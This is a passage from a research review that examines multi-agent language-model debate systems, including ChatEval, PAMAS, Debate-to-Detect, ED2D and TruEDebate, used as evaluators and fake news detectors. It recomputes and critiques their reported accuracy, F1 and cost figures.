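3. The program adds this message to the other agents' histories, and the next agent writes.
4. Once all the agents have written, a new round begins. There are T rounds in total.
5. The program extracts a verdict from each agent and takes the majority. If the task calls for a rating, it takes the average instead.

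Agent n writes the message h = M(x, r, H), where M is the model, x is the material to judge, r is the agent's role and H is its history so far.

When agents speak in turn, the order can matter, because the first agent writes without seeing any other opinion and the others read its message before writing their own. In simultaneous talk, all the agents write at once, and the program shares their messages only at the end of the round. A third version adds a summariser, an extra copy of the model that condenses the messages after each round, and the agents read the summary instead of the full text.

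No version requires the agents to agree, so an agent can keep its opinion to the end and be outvoted. With the default of two agents, there is a majority only if both agree, and the paper gives no rule for a tie. The published pseudocode adds each message only to the histories of the speaker and the agents after it in the order, so the first agent would never see a reply. But the first agent does answer the others in the paper's sample discussion, so the actual program must work differently.

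Two agents debating for two rounds make four calls to the model, and three agents with a summariser make eight. Token use rises faster than the number of calls, because every agent rereads the growing discussion. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) estimates token use for a different debate program running OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B. A debate among three agents took 15 calls and about 9,800 tokens per question, while a single answer took one call and about 700 tokens. About 94% of the debate's tokens were text that the agents read.

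### A discussion about stress

Chan and colleagues print one discussion among three agents, Alice, Bob and Carol, about two answers to a question about how best to deal with stress. Assistant 1 gives seven tips, including exercise, sleep, meditation and time with friends. Assistant 2 gives eight fairly similar tips with a little more explanation.

Alice speaks first and leans towards Assistant 2, which "went a step further" by mentioning mindfulness, social support and specific relaxation techniques. Bob agrees but points out that Assistant 1 is more concise, and asks whether detail or brevity would help a reader more. Carol answers that this depends on the reader and calls the two responses equally valuable.

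In the second round, Alice acknowledges both points but still slightly prefers Assistant 2. Bob now argues that an overwhelmed person might want the short answer while someone looking for options might want the long one, so neither is clearly better. Carol agrees with Bob. According to the final message, both assistants did equally well, and the human annotators had also called it a tie.

The researchers see valuable behaviour in this exchange, such as Bob's alternative view and Alice's persistence. It seems a sensible conversation about taste, but Alice's opening argument contains a factual slip. She credits Assistant 2 with going a step further on meditation and social contact, but Assistant 1 had also recommended both. Neither Bob nor Carol corrects this, although both answers are in their prompts. The slip made no difference to the verdict, but a panel that judges truth would mainly have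 to check statements of this kind.

### Eighty questions

The main test used 80 open-ended questions, each with one answer from ChatGPT and one from Vicuna-13B, a smaller open model. Half the answers the ChatGPT panel judged therefore came from its own model. Three people had compared each pair, and their majority verdict was treated as correct. The table converts the reported accuracies into numbers of questions.

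| Judge | Matches with the human verdict, of 80 | Accuracy | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, single | 43 | 53.8% | 0.27 |
| ChatGPT, two agents with the same role | 43 | 53.8% | 0.25 |
| ChatGPT, two agents with different roles | 48 | 60.0% | 0.33 |
| ChatGPT, three agents, simultaneous talk | 44 | 55.0% | 0.28 |
| ChatGPT, three agents, with summariser | 44 | 55.0% | 0.27 |
| GPT-4, single | 49 | 61.3% | 0.36 |
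| GPT-4, two agents with different roles | 51 | 63.8% | 0.40 |
| Human annotators, average | 57 | 71.7% | 0.54 |

Discussion improved ChatGPT's result by five questions and GPT-4's by two. These differences are too small to establish much. In the most favourable case, the ChatGPT panel corrected five of the single model's verdicts and spoiled none. If changes were equally likely to help or hurt, five would all go the same way one time in 16, and two would do so half the time. The human figure is also slightly inflated, because each annotator's vote helped to decide the majority.

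The paper's most cited result is that the agents need different roles. When Chan and colleagues gave both agents the same neutral description, the panel matched the human verdict on 43 questions, as many as the single model. This is unsurprising, because at a temperature of 0 an agent with a neutral role starts from nearly the same prompt as the single model and will usually write nearly the same thing. A second such agent is then unlikely to disagree. Still, the evidence that different roles help is the same five questions.

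A better control would have been a single model given one of the roles. The single-model prompt had no role description, so the panel may have done better because one role, perhaps the Critic, was a better instruction than none. In that case, a single model with that role would achieve the same improvement in one call instead of four.

The number of agents had a modest effect. Accuracy peaked at 62.5% with three or four roles and fell with five. Extra rounds of discussion brought no clear improvement, which the researchers attribute to the growing length of the prompt. In the comparison of communication strategies, three agents speaking one by one for two rounds scored only 60.0%, although this seems to be the same setup that scored 62.5% with three roles. The difference is two questions, as much as GPT-4 gained from discussion.

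The same caution applies to comparing the discussion strategies. One-by-one beat simultaneous talk by four questions, and simultaneous talk beat the single model by one. Chan and colleagues call it noteworthy that even the weaker strategies exceeded the single model, but a one-question lead is no evidence that simultaneous talk is better.

### Dialogue ratings

In the other test, agents rated replies from six chatbot systems in each of 60 conversations. The researchers compared these ratings with human ones using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. G-EVAL, an earlier method, uses a single model that writes out its evaluation steps and then weights the possible scores by their probability.

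| GPT-4's correlation with human ratings | G-EVAL | Single agent | Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness | 0.565 | 0.532 | 0.630 |
| Coherence | 0.605 | 0.591 | 0.619 |
| Engagingness | 0.631 | 0.734 | 0.765 |
| Groundedness | 0.551 | 0.774 | 0.722 |
| Average | 0.588 | 0.658 | 0.684 |

The paper reports a 16.3% improvement, from G-EVAL's 0.588 to the panel's 0.684. But a single GPT-4 with ChatEval's own prompt already reached 0.658, so discussion added 0.026, or 4%, almost all of it from naturalness. With ChatGPT, discussion raised the average only from 0.544 to 0.552, below the 0.585 that G-EVAL achieved with a model of the same generation.

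In a review of such judges, Yu describes ChatEval's gain as roughly 10–16% over single-agent prompting. The comparison is with G-EVAL, which does use a single model, so the description is defensible, but readers would naturally attribute the gain to discussion. Yu also presents the figure as a result for both tests, although it comes only from the dialogue ratings.

Groundedness is the most relevant of the four qualities to fact-checking, because it measures roughly whether a reply uses the background facts supplied with the conversation. With discussion, GPT-4's correlation on groundedness fell from 0.774 to 0.722, while ChatGPT's rose from 0.576 to 0.602. These results give no clear reason to expect a panel to also be better at judging facts.

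Later designs gave the agents more specific roles. Yu describes DEBATE, in which a critic challenges the score another agent proposed, and CourtEval, in which a critic and a defender argue before the grader revises the score. MAJ-EVAL derives its roles from documents in the relevant field. For a medical summary, it might create a clinician concerned with accuracy and a patient concerned with readability. All three reportedly agree with human raters better than single judges do, but the human raters were again rating quality.

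### From preferences to facts

The procedure needs few changes to produce true/false verdicts. A claim such as "Lisbon has banned bicycles from its city centre" replaces the question and the two answers, and the agents give a label or a truth score. A fact-checker, a journalist and a local resident could replace the original roles. An odd number of agents avoids ties when there are only two labels.

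Voting and averaging can produce different verdicts. Suppose three agents give a claim truth scores of 60, 55 and 5. With a cut-off of 50, two of the three vote "true", but the average is 40, which means "false". Averaging lets one confident agent outweigh two hesitant ones, which is useful if its score is based on accurate information but harmful if it has made something up.

The larger change is that the verdict has to match a fact instead of a majority opinion. In the test with 80 questions, the correct answer was the majority opinion of three people, and any one of them agreed with it only about 72% of the time. A panel with varied roles can plausibly imitate a group of people with varied tastes. But whether Lisbon has the ban doesn't depend on how many agents vote that it does. If the model's training data contains nothing about the ban, assigning roles such as psychologist and scientist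 doesn't supply the missing information.

Voting can still remove random errors. If an agent answers correctly with probability q, and the agents err independently, a majority of three is correct with probability

q³ + 3q²(1 − q).

If agents vote independently and each is right about a claim with probability q, the majority is more likely to be right than a single agent when q is above one half, and less likely when q is below it. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on 70 claims but only 20% of the time on another 30, because it has learned false information about them. On average, one agent would get 63 + 6 = 69 right, and a majority vote of three independent agents would get 68 + 3 = 71 right. A very large panel would get 70 right, all of the first group and none of the second. More votes make the model's answers more consistent but cannot add knowledge it lacks. Discussion could in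 principle do more than voting, if one agent recalls a relevant fact and the others recognise it as correct.

The tendency to compromise is another difference. Alice, Bob and Carol settled on "it depends", which was a good answer about stress tips but would evade the question for most factual claims. It might still suit a statement that lacks context.

One way to reduce the agents' shared ignorance is to give them different evidence as well as different roles. *ZoFia* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), which cites ChatEval as pioneering work, uses such a panel. A linguist reads only the article and assesses five aspects of its language, each in a separate session so that one assessment does not influence the next. A domain expert, whose profession the system picks to suit the topic, also receives Wikipedia summaries about the people and things in the article. The expert looks for conflicts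 with common sense and gaps in the logic. A claim extractor then breaks the article into a core claim and several subsidiary ones, and a claim verifier checks each against text from a web search.

These roles are much closer to fact-checking work than ChatEval's were. The agents also write their analyses independently before debating, which helps preserve the differences between them. Wu and colleagues report that the whole system outperformed earlier zero-shot methods on two datasets. Because the system also uses web search and debate, this result cannot show what the roles alone contribute.

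### ChatEval on fake news

In *The Truth Becomes Clearer Through Debate!*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran ChatEval on fake news as a baseline for their own debate system. They used the same GossipCop and Weibo21 test sets as Hu and colleagues, so the scores can be compared with those of GPT-3.5 and BERT.

| | English, macro-F1 | English, accuracy | Chinese, macro-F1 | Chinese, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
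| GPT-3.5, best prompt | 0.702 | 0.813 | 0.725 | 0.734 |
| GPT-4o-mini, single | 0.691 | 0.845 | 0.725 | 0.746 |
| ChatEval, one-by-one | 0.733 | 0.860 | 0.694 | 0.717 |
| ChatEval, simultaneous talk | 0.738 | 0.869 | 0.694 | 0.719 |
| BERT, fine-tuned | 0.765 | 0.862 | 0.753 | 0.754 |

The panels presumably used GPT-4o-mini, the model behind the researchers' own system. The simultaneous-talk panel's macro-F1 was 4.7 points higher than that model's alone in English and 3.1 points lower in Chinese. BERT had a higher macro-F1 than either panel in both languages. The order of speaking seemed to matter on the 80 questions but made almost no difference on these much larger test sets.

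The number of fakes caught, calculated from accuracy and F1 as for GPT-3.5 and BERT earlier, helps to explain the split between the languages. In English, the single model and the simultaneous panel each flagged about 135 of the 1,258 articles as fake. About 87 of the single model's flags were correct, compared with 102 of the panel's, so the panel was better at picking out the fakes.

In Chinese, the panel flagged about 584 items as fake. The single model flagged between 690 and 750, a range because its reported accuracy does not quite fit its F1 scores. The panel correctly flagged 425 of the 814 fakes, or 52%, and the single model a little over 60%. Roughly 73% of the panel's flags were correct, about the same as for the single model. The Chinese panel seems to have been less likely to call an item fake and no better at recognising fakes.

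If this is what happened, a different voting rule might recover part of the loss. Instead of taking a majority vote, a platform could flag an item if any one of three agents calls it fake, though this would produce more false alarms. Choosing the rule well would require labelled data, much like tuning a cut-off.

The English panel also compares better with BERT than its macro-F1 suggests. With simultaneous talk, its accuracy was slightly higher than BERT's. It caught fewer fakes (102 against 139) but also wrongly flagged fewer real articles (about 33, against 78). A platform that mainly wants to avoid false accusations could reasonably prefer the panel, leaving aside the cost of its many model calls.

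These results call for some caution because researchers have little reason to tune a baseline they hope to beat. Liu and colleagues also do not say how many agents they used or which roles the agents had. If they kept the original roles or used a single neutral one, a better choice might have helped. The fake news paper by He and colleagues repeats the scores, but a note under its table attributes them to Liu and colleagues, so they are not a replication. The paper also adds a fine-tuned RoBERTa, which scored 0.765 in English and 0.753 in Chinese, the same as BERT.

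### Different roles or different inputs

Jeptoo and Sun (2025), in *Enhancing Fake News Detection with Large Language Models Through Multi-agent Debates*, tested role diversity on fake news. They compared a panel whose agents all had the same prompt with one whose agents took on different roles, such as fact-checker, journalist and data scientist. On articles from PolitiFact and GossipCop, both panels did better than a single model, and the panel with different roles did best.

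The ranking supports Chan and colleagues' finding that different roles help, this time for judging truth. Identical roles also helped in the newer experiment, though they had added nothing on the 80 questions. Perhaps the agents' answers varied more in the newer experiment, so that even identical agents had something to discuss. The ranking alone does not show whether the gains would matter in practice, or whether the panel matched a trained classifier.

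It also leaves open whether one good role would have done as well. *Large Language Model Agent for Fake News Detection* (2024) reports scores on datasets with the same two names that suggest it might. With a plain zero-shot prompt, the language model's F1 was 0.61 on GossipCop and 0.73 on PolitiFact. With a prompt only about common sense, F1 rose to 0.76 and 0.80. Fine-tuned BERT scored 0.79 and 0.85. A single narrow instruction closed most of the gap to BERT on GossipCop without any discussion. Some other narrow instructions helped much less, and one about language lowered the GossipCop score to 0.53. A panel with varied roles may therefore do well partly because it is likely to include a good one. To isolate the effect of discussion, an experiment would have to compare the panel with its best role alone and with the same roles voting separately.

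Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *PAMAS*, argue that giving agents different roles is not enough if they all read the same material. A misleading article may consist mostly of accurate, ordinary sentences with one or two suspicious details. An agent that reads the whole article tends to find it normal, and one that notices a suspicious detail may give way when the others report nothing wrong. They call this information drowning. The fall in flagged items on the Chinese test set would fit their account, but in English the panel flagged as many items as the single model, so information drowning is at most a partial explanation.

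In their system, agents called Auditors each see only some features of an item, such as its emotional tone or the consistency of its statements. Coordinators combine the Auditors' verdicts by a weighted vote. With d = 1 for misinformation and d = 0 otherwise, a Coordinator flags the item if

Σ w(2d − 1) > 0,

where w is the weight of each Auditor, based largely on how often it has been right. If an Auditor with weight 0.73 votes to flag an item and one with weight 0.41 votes against, the sum is 0.32 and the Coordinator flags it. A Decision-Maker with access to everything then gives the final verdict.

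The system also removes agents that add nothing. It scores each agent by how much accuracy the group would lose without it, minus a penalty for giving the same verdicts as the others. This measures diversity by the agents' verdicts, which is a better test than comparing how different their role descriptions sound.

On PolitiFact articles, Wang and colleagues compared their system with a single model, trained detectors and six existing ways of connecting agents.

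| PolitiFact articles | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Single model, plain prompt | 87.2% |
| Simple neural network, trained | 91.5% |
| Single agent with domain knowledge and memory | 92.7% |
| Six existing multi-agent layouts | 93.1–94.2% |
| BREAK, a trained fake news detector | 94.7% |
| PAMAS | 96.4% |

The largest step, 5.4 points, comes from giving a single agent domain knowledge and a memory of past cases. Connecting several agents in one of the existing layouts adds between 0.5 and 1.6 points to that. The layout called "graph", in which agents exchange messages freely, is probably the nearest to ChatEval, and it scored 93.3%. (Accuracy is the safer measure here, because some of the reported F1 scores are higher than both the precision and the recall they combine, which is impossible.)

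PAMAS beat all of these, but it is not a zero-shot judge. Like the trained classifiers, it learns from correct labels, which it compares with its own verdicts to set its weights and fill its memory. The experiments also don't isolate the effect of restricting what the Auditors see. Wang and colleagues tried versions without the pruning, the memory corrections and a shortcut that skips unneeded agents, but in all of them the Auditors saw only part of each item. A version in which they saw everything would have tested the drowning explanation directly.

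Replacing the vote with a final arbiter also has a drawback, because the arbiter can overrule a correct majority. One of the failures that Wang and colleagues describe occurred in a test on user accounts. Most of the Coordinators correctly judged an account harmless, but the Decision-Maker flagged it, citing unusual activity.

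## Debate systems built for fake news: Debate-to-Detect, ED2D and TruEDebate

ChatEval's agents can take any view, so they could all accept a false article. Debates designed for fake news usually assign sides instead, so some agents must argue that each item is real and others that it is fake. Debate-to-Detect and its successor ED2D do this with prompts alone. TruEDebate holds a similar debate, but a classifier trained on labelled news gives the verdict. All three scored higher than a single prompted model, but it is less clear how much of the improvement comes from the debate.

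### How Debate-to-Detect reaches a verdict

Debate-to-Detect uses 14 agents, all of them copies of GPT-4o with different instructions. Han and colleagues describe the procedure as follows.

1. The model names the subject area of the item in one or two words, such as "health" or "finance".
2. It writes a professional profile of three or four sentences for each agent. One of the paper's examples is a health communications expert with ten years' experience of working alongside doctors and researchers.
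3. Four affirmative agents argue that the item is real, and four negative agents argue that it is fake. They go through opening statements, rebuttals, a free debate and closing statements, apparently with one agent per side in each stage.
4. Before each turn, the model condenses the debate so far into a summary, called the shared memory, which the next speaker reads.
5. In the fifth stage, one judge writes a neutral synopsis of the debate. Five other judges each score both sides on one dimension: factuality, source reliability, reasoning quality, clarity or ethics.

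Each of these five judges divides seven points between the sides in whole numbers. If the affirmative side's scores are a₁ to a₅, the totals are

A = a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + a₄ + a₅ and N = 35 − A.

A tie is impossible because it would require A = 17.5, and the scores are whole numbers. The system labels the item real if A is at least 18 and fake otherwise.

This rule always produces a verdict, even when the item doesn't justify one. A score of 18 to 17 gets the same label as 30 to 5. A user could treat a narrow margin as a sign of doubt, but Han and colleagues do not report whether verdicts with narrow margins were wrong more often.

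The five dimensions also count equally, although only some of them concern truth. Suppose the judges favour the affirmative side, which defends the item, by 5:2 on factuality and 4:3 on sources, but favour the negative side by 4:3 on reasoning, 5:2 on clarity and 4:3 on ethics. The affirmative side loses 17 to 18, and the system labels the item fake even though the factuality judge clearly favoured the side defending it.

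The judges' published instructions have a slot for the condensed debate but none for the news item. Unless the program adds the item elsewhere, the judges' only information about it comes from the debate summary.

### The liquor claim

A post in Weibo21 claimed that drinking high-proof liquor prevents COVID-19 infection. The affirmative side opened with anecdotes and a misquoted doctor, and the negative side answered with epidemiology. In the rebuttals, the negative side cited the original interview to show that the doctor had not endorsed drinking, and the affirmative side questioned the credibility of mainstream media. Later, the affirmative side brought up traditional Chinese spirits, and the negative side cited World Health Organization figures for how much ethanol it takes to inactivate a virus.

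| Dimension | Affirmative (real) | Negative (fake) |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 2 | 5 |
| Source reliability | 1 | 6 |
| Reasoning quality | 2 | 5 |
| Clarity | 3 | 4 |
| Ethics | 2 | 5 |
| Total | 10 | 25 |

The verdict, fake, is correct. Han and colleagues see the exchange as progressively refining the evidence, and the arguments do become more specific. But Debate-to-Detect has no retrieval, so the interview and the ethanol figures came from GPT-4o's weights. An invented interview might have earned the same six points for source reliability, because neither the opponents nor the judges could look it up. Being unable to check evidence matters more here than it would in a free discussion, because half of the debaters are told to defend the wrong answer on every item.

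### ED2D adds a search

ED2D, which Han and colleagues introduced in *Beyond Detection*, keeps the same five stages and gives the debaters outside evidence. The model picks out up to five people, things or concepts in the claim, and software looks them up in Wikipedia. The model then marks each retrieved passage as supporting the claim, refuting it or neutral. During the free debate, the two sides use the supporting and refuting passages, and the judges can also consult the neutral ones.

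In a debate over the Snopes25 claim that flushing a toilet with the lid open releases pathogens into the air, the affirmative side cited Wikipedia passages about airborne droplets from flushing. The negative side replied that there was little direct evidence of anyone catching a disease this way. The judges decided for the affirmative side, which agrees with Snopes. One of their reasons was that side's appeal to the precautionary principle, the idea that people should avoid possible harms before they are proven, which supports closing the lid but isn't evidence that flushing releases pathogens.

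### All the methods side by side

The ED2D paper compares both systems with two trained classifiers and with simpler uses of GPT-4o, such as self-reflection, in which the model criticises and revises its own answer until it finds nothing more to improve.

| Accuracy (%) | Weibo21 | FakeNewsDataset | Snopes25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, zero-shot | 67.11 | 66.31 | 60.04 |
| GPT-4o, chain-of-thought | 74.04 | 72.32 | 66.74 |
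| GPT-4o, self-reflection | 76.33 | 73.71 | 64.96 |
| GPT-4o, standard debate | 77.02 | 74.79 | 68.53 |
| BERT, fine-tuned | 75.64 | 78.30 | 73.55 |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 79.82 | 81.17 | 75.26 |
| Debate-to-Detect | 82.17 | 81.65 | 74.11 |
| ED2D | 83.59 | 84.45 | 77.90 |

On Weibo21, Debate-to-Detect scored 15 points higher than the zero-shot prompt. A single chain-of-thought call scored almost seven points higher than zero-shot, and self-reflection added another 2.3.

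Standard debate then improved on self-reflection by only 0.7 points, or 33 posts out of 4,834. On FakeNewsDataset it gained 1.1 points, or ten items. Both gains are about the size of the scores' standard errors. The gain on Snopes25 was larger, at 3.6 points, but self-reflection had done worse there than plain chain-of-thought, which standard debate beat by only eight claims out of 448. Two debaters with generic roles therefore improved little on one model rereading its own answer.

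Debate-to-Detect's more elaborate format gained another five to seven points over standard debate on all three datasets. The gain is substantial, and its consistency makes luck unlikely.

The comparison with RoBERTa is much closer. Debate-to-Detect led by 2.4 points on Weibo21 and half a point on FakeNewsDataset, but trailed by 1.2 points on Snopes25. The FakeNewsDataset lead disappears with the later paper's figures for RoBERTa, whose F1 of 82.19 is slightly higher than Debate-to-Detect's 81.94. The later paper lists accuracies one point higher for both BERT and RoBERTa than the earlier paper did. Several of their other scores differ by exactly one or three points, which looks more like corrections or typing errors than a new run.

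The trained classifiers may not have been tested on the same posts as the GPT-4o methods. For the GPT-4o methods on Weibo21, the reported accuracy, precision and recall are all consistent with testing on the full set of 4,834 posts. BERT's precision and recall would imply an accuracy of about 78% on that set, but its reported accuracy is 75.6%. Han and colleagues probably tested BERT and RoBERTa on only part of the data because they needed the rest for training. They do not describe the split, but if it was random, near-copies of the same rumour in the training and test sets could have inflated the classifiers' scores, as they did in the experiments by Mu and colleagues.

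### Twelve claims on Snopes25

ED2D had the highest accuracy on all three datasets, and Han and colleagues take its result on Snopes25 as a sign that it generalises well to claims from after the training cutoff. ED2D classified 349 of the 448 Snopes25 claims correctly, against 332 for Debate-to-Detect. RoBERTa's accuracy corresponds to 337.2 correct claims, about 12 fewer than ED2D. Because 337.2 is not a whole number, RoBERTa's accuracy is probably an average over several runs or test portions.

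Whether a difference of 12 claims could be luck depends on how often the two systems disagreed. If they were equally good and disagreed on D claims, the difference would have a standard deviation of √D, so a difference of 12 would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level only if D were below about 38. ED2D made 99 errors and RoBERTa about 111, so for D to be that low, RoBERTa would have to share at least 87 of ED2D's errors. That much overlap is very unlikely between two systems this different. If their errors were independent, they would disagree on about 160 claims, and a difference of 12 could easily be luck.

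Han and colleagues also do not explain where they got the labelled examples to fine-tune the small models, BERT and RoBERTa, for Snopes25. They may have trained on part of the 448 claims and tested on the rest, perhaps with cross-validation. In that case, RoBERTa had at most a few hundred short claims to learn from, and it may have picked up how Snopes tends to word claims it rates false. Or they may have trained it on one of the other datasets. An accuracy of 75% would then be surprisingly good, because RoBERTa did badly when Pelrine and colleagues trained it on LIAR and tested it on CT-FAN-22.

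RoBERTa dates from 2019 and can contain very little information about the events of 2025, so it must have relied mainly on wording and subject matter. Debate-to-Detect did no better, which suggests that GPT-4o either had little information about these claims or used it poorly, even with eight debaters to draw it out. Search helped ED2D classify 17 more claims correctly than Debate-to-Detect, which is consistent with a lack of information.

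### What 14 agents cost

In the default setup, the eight debaters presumably speak once each and the six judges write once each. The system also calls GPT-4o to name the subject area, write the profiles and summarize the debate, so a single verdict probably takes more than thirty calls. Han and colleagues acknowledge that the cost would make real-time monitoring of social media difficult.

A fair test of debate would give the simpler methods a similar amount of compute, for instance by sampling thirty chain-of-thought answers and taking the most common one. The papers don't include this comparison. On other tasks, *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) and *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) found that debate was often no better than a single model using a similar amount of compute or less.

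Han and colleagues ran one experiment on budgets by varying prompt length. They shortened the prompts for Debate-to-Detect and enriched those for standard debate in two steps.

| Prompt tokens, Debate-to-Detect | Prompt tokens, standard debate | F1, Debate-to-Detect | F1, standard debate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 480 | 226 | 81.97 | 76.52 | 5.45 |
| 428 | 276 | 81.60 | 77.55 | 4.05 |
| 354 | 319 | 80.44 | 77.92 | 2.52 |

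They conclude that the advantage comes from the structure of the debate, not the number of tokens, but more than half of it disappeared once the prompts were of similar length. Some of that loss may still be due to structure, because shortening the prompts could have removed instructions for each stage. The remaining gap of 2.5 points was still not measured with equal compute. The experiment left the number of agents unchanged, and a few hundred prompt tokens are a small part of what 14 agents read and write.

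Newer systems can use less computation. *MRAFnd* (2026), which checks news with pictures, has two analyst agents write independent reports from opposed sets of findings. It calls on a third agent only if their verdicts differ.

### Which parts of the system matter

Han and colleagues also removed one component at a time. The scores are F1 for fake items.

| | Weibo21 | FakeNewsDataset |
|---|---|---|
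| Debate-to-Detect | 81.97 | 81.94 |
| Four identical rounds instead of distinct stages | 79.98 | 78.56 |
| Generic profiles instead of expert ones | 78.72 | 78.45 |
| Score for factuality only | 78.36 | 76.84 |
| Standard debate | 76.52 | 74.97 |

Removing each of the three components lowered the score. On Weibo21, the three losses add up to 8.9 points, but the full system led standard debate by only 5.5. The components must therefore depend on one another to some extent, so the losses do not measure their separate contributions.

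Scoring five dimensions mattered most, which is odd because the task is only to decide whether the item is true. Clarity and ethics may be useful cues, since fake posts are often sloppy or inflammatory. The number of judges may also explain the result. The system presumably needed only one scoring judge instead of five when it scored factuality alone, and a sum of five noisy scores is more stable than a single score. A test with five judges who all scored factuality would have helped to separate these explanations.

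In another experiment, Han and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with a different model in one stage at a time, using FakeNewsDataset. Performance was most sensitive to the model used in the judging stage. F1 rose from 81.55 to 84.58 with the newer GPT-4.1 as the judges and fell to 74.68 with GPT-3.5, slightly below the 74.97 of standard debate run entirely on GPT-4o.

This is unsurprising, because choosing between a side that argues "real" and one that argues "fake" is the same as the original task. The judges may be using the arguments, or they may be largely ignoring the debate and applying their own knowledge of the subject. The paper doesn't test GPT-4.1 alone on the same items, so it is unclear how much of the three-point gain came from having a better model.

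The verdicts were fairly stable when the speaking order or the names of the sides changed. When Han and colleagues let the negative side speak first on 100 fake and 100 real items, 12 of the 200 verdicts changed. Renaming the sides "Supporter" and "Skeptic" changed nine. These counts may overstate the effect of order and names, because the debaters run at a temperature of 0.7 and a plain repeat would probably change some verdicts too.

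Longer articles seemed to benefit from longer debates. The best number of rounds was four for texts under 100 words, five for texts of 100 to 300 words and six for texts of 300 to 400 words. The pattern is plausible, but each group had only 50 items, so a single misclassified item changes accuracy by two points.

### New stories and discarded posts

To check that GPT-4o was not just relying on old rumours in its training data, Han and colleagues collected 596 news items dated January to April 2025 from a Chinese rumour-debunking platform. They give the model's training cutoff as June 2024.

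| 596 items from 2025 | Accuracy (%) | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, zero-shot | 74.50 | 68.46 |
| Standard debate | 78.69 | 73.92 |
| Debate-to-Detect | 83.92 | 79.83 |

Debate-to-Detect leads standard debate by 5.2 points, almost the same margin as on Weibo21, which is good evidence that its advantage doesn't depend on memorised verdicts. The researchers also searched for each of the 254 fake items and found no word-for-word copies from before the cutoff, although an old rumour can easily be reworded.

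The test is weaker evidence of how the system would handle new stories in general. Zero-shot GPT-4o scored seven points higher on these items than on the older ones in Weibo21, so they were probably easier. Han and colleagues do not explain how a debunking site supplied 342 real items. If many of them were official clarifications, their tone alone would identify them as real. The test also leaves out BERT and RoBERTa, so it cannot show whether debate handles new stories better than a trained classifier does.

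The scores on Weibo21 come from the cleaned version of the dataset, without its uncheckable posts and the longest 5% of texts. On the version before cleaning, with 5,751 posts, Debate-to-Detect's accuracy fell from 82.17% to 78.79%. Its recall for fakes fell from 82.55% to 72.20%, while its precision hardly changed. (Even this version is much smaller than the original dataset.)

These percentages make it possible to estimate what the system did with the 917 discarded posts.

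| | Cleaned version | Before cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| Fake posts | 2,373 | 2,795 |
| Fakes caught | 1,959 | 2,018 |
| Real posts | 2,461 | 2,956 |
| Real posts called fake | 448 | 443 |

If its verdicts on the other posts stayed about the same, Debate-to-Detect labelled nearly all the discarded posts real, catching only about 59 of the 422 fakes and flagging almost none of the real posts. That is defensible for a post like "It's heartbreaking!", but a system that must always give a verdict cannot distinguish a true post from one with nothing to check.

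Removing such posts is reasonable if the aim is to measure fact-checking. It doesn't explain the gain over the zero-shot prompt, which was 13.7 points even on the uncleaned data. It may have affected the comparison with RoBERTa, which Han and colleagues did not test on the uncleaned data. Discarding uncheckable posts could remove the kind of advantage RoBERTa had on the impossible statements in LIAR-New. A real platform would still contain these posts, and somebody would have to filter them out before the debate started.

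### TruEDebate: a trained reader of debates

Liu and colleagues introduced TruEDebate (TED) in the same paper in which they tested ChatEval on fake news. Two teams of agents, all running GPT-4o-mini, argue for and against the article through opening statements, cross-examination with rebuttals, and closing statements. Another copy of the model, the Synthesis Agent, then writes a report on the debate. It is instructed to check whether the news contains specific details, cites reliable sources, keeps a neutral tone, avoids emotional language and could be confirmed elsewhere. TED cannot check for confirmation elsewhere because it has no retrieval.

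The Analysis Agent produces the final verdict. It is a neural network built around BERT, not a prompted language model, and it works in four steps.

1. BERT turns each contribution to the debate into a vector. The system attaches a second vector for the speaker's role, such as opening speaker or questioner.
2. The contributions become the nodes of a graph, with links that follow the order of the debate and who responded to whom. A graph attention network updates each node from its neighbours by

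   hᵢ′ = σ(Σⱼ αᵢⱼ W hⱼ),

   where hⱼ is the vector of a neighbouring contribution, αᵢⱼ is the weight it receives, W is a matrix of learned numbers and σ is a simple nonlinear function.
3. The system averages all the nodes into one vector g for the whole debate. BERT also turns the news item into a vector e, and an attention layer combines e and g into a vector c.
4. A final layer converts g and c into probabilities for "real" and "fake".

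Training adjusts the Analysis Agent on the same labelled items that Hu and colleagues used for BERT, so TED is not a zero-shot judge. The debaters and the Synthesis Agent need no training, but the system must run a debate for each training item, more than 9,000 in total, before it can judge anything new.

An attention layer assigns weights that add up to 1 to its input vectors. In the published formula for step 3, the only input vector is g, so its weight is 1 whatever the news item contains, and c does not depend on e. If the program follows the formula, the classifier receives the news only through the debaters' descriptions. The actual program may well differ, because Liu and colleagues also report a score for a version without debaters, which must have received the news in some other way.

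Their experiments with parts removed show what the training contributes.

| Macro-F1 | English (GossipCop) | Chinese (Weibo21) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 0.691 | 0.725 |
| TED without the trained Analysis Agent | 0.729 | 0.737 |
| BERT, fine-tuned | 0.765 | 0.753 |
| TED without the debate | 0.780 | 0.767 |
| TED without the Synthesis Agent | 0.792 | 0.771 |
| ARG | 0.790 | 0.784 |
| TED | 0.803 | 0.795 |

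The debate alone did better than GPT-4o-mini alone but worse than an ordinary BERT. The trained part alone did slightly better than BERT. Adding the debate to the trained part gained 2.3 points in English and 2.8 in Chinese, while adding the trained part to the debate gained 7.4 and 5.8. So the debate helps, but as input to a classifier. Liu and colleagues call the structured format crucial for the best performance. This is true of their own system but too strong in general, because ARG scored only about one point lower than TED with advice from the older GPT-3.5, and He and colleagues' FACTGUARD, which uses no debate, did about as well as TED.

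The kind of error TED avoids is more interesting than its average score. One can again estimate the counts from the reported accuracy and F1.

| | Fakes caught | Real items called fake |
|---|---|---|
| English, BERT | 139 of 234 | 78 |
| English, TED | 140 of 234 | 42 |
| Chinese, BERT | 672 of 814 | 338 |
| Chinese, TED | 675 of 814 | 255 |

TED caught about as many fakes as BERT but raised far fewer false alarms. Perhaps the agents defending an article often find a good reason to believe it, whereas BERT reacts only to a suspicious style. Nearly halving the false alarms in English might justify a lot of extra computing for a platform that worries about wrongly accusing publishers.

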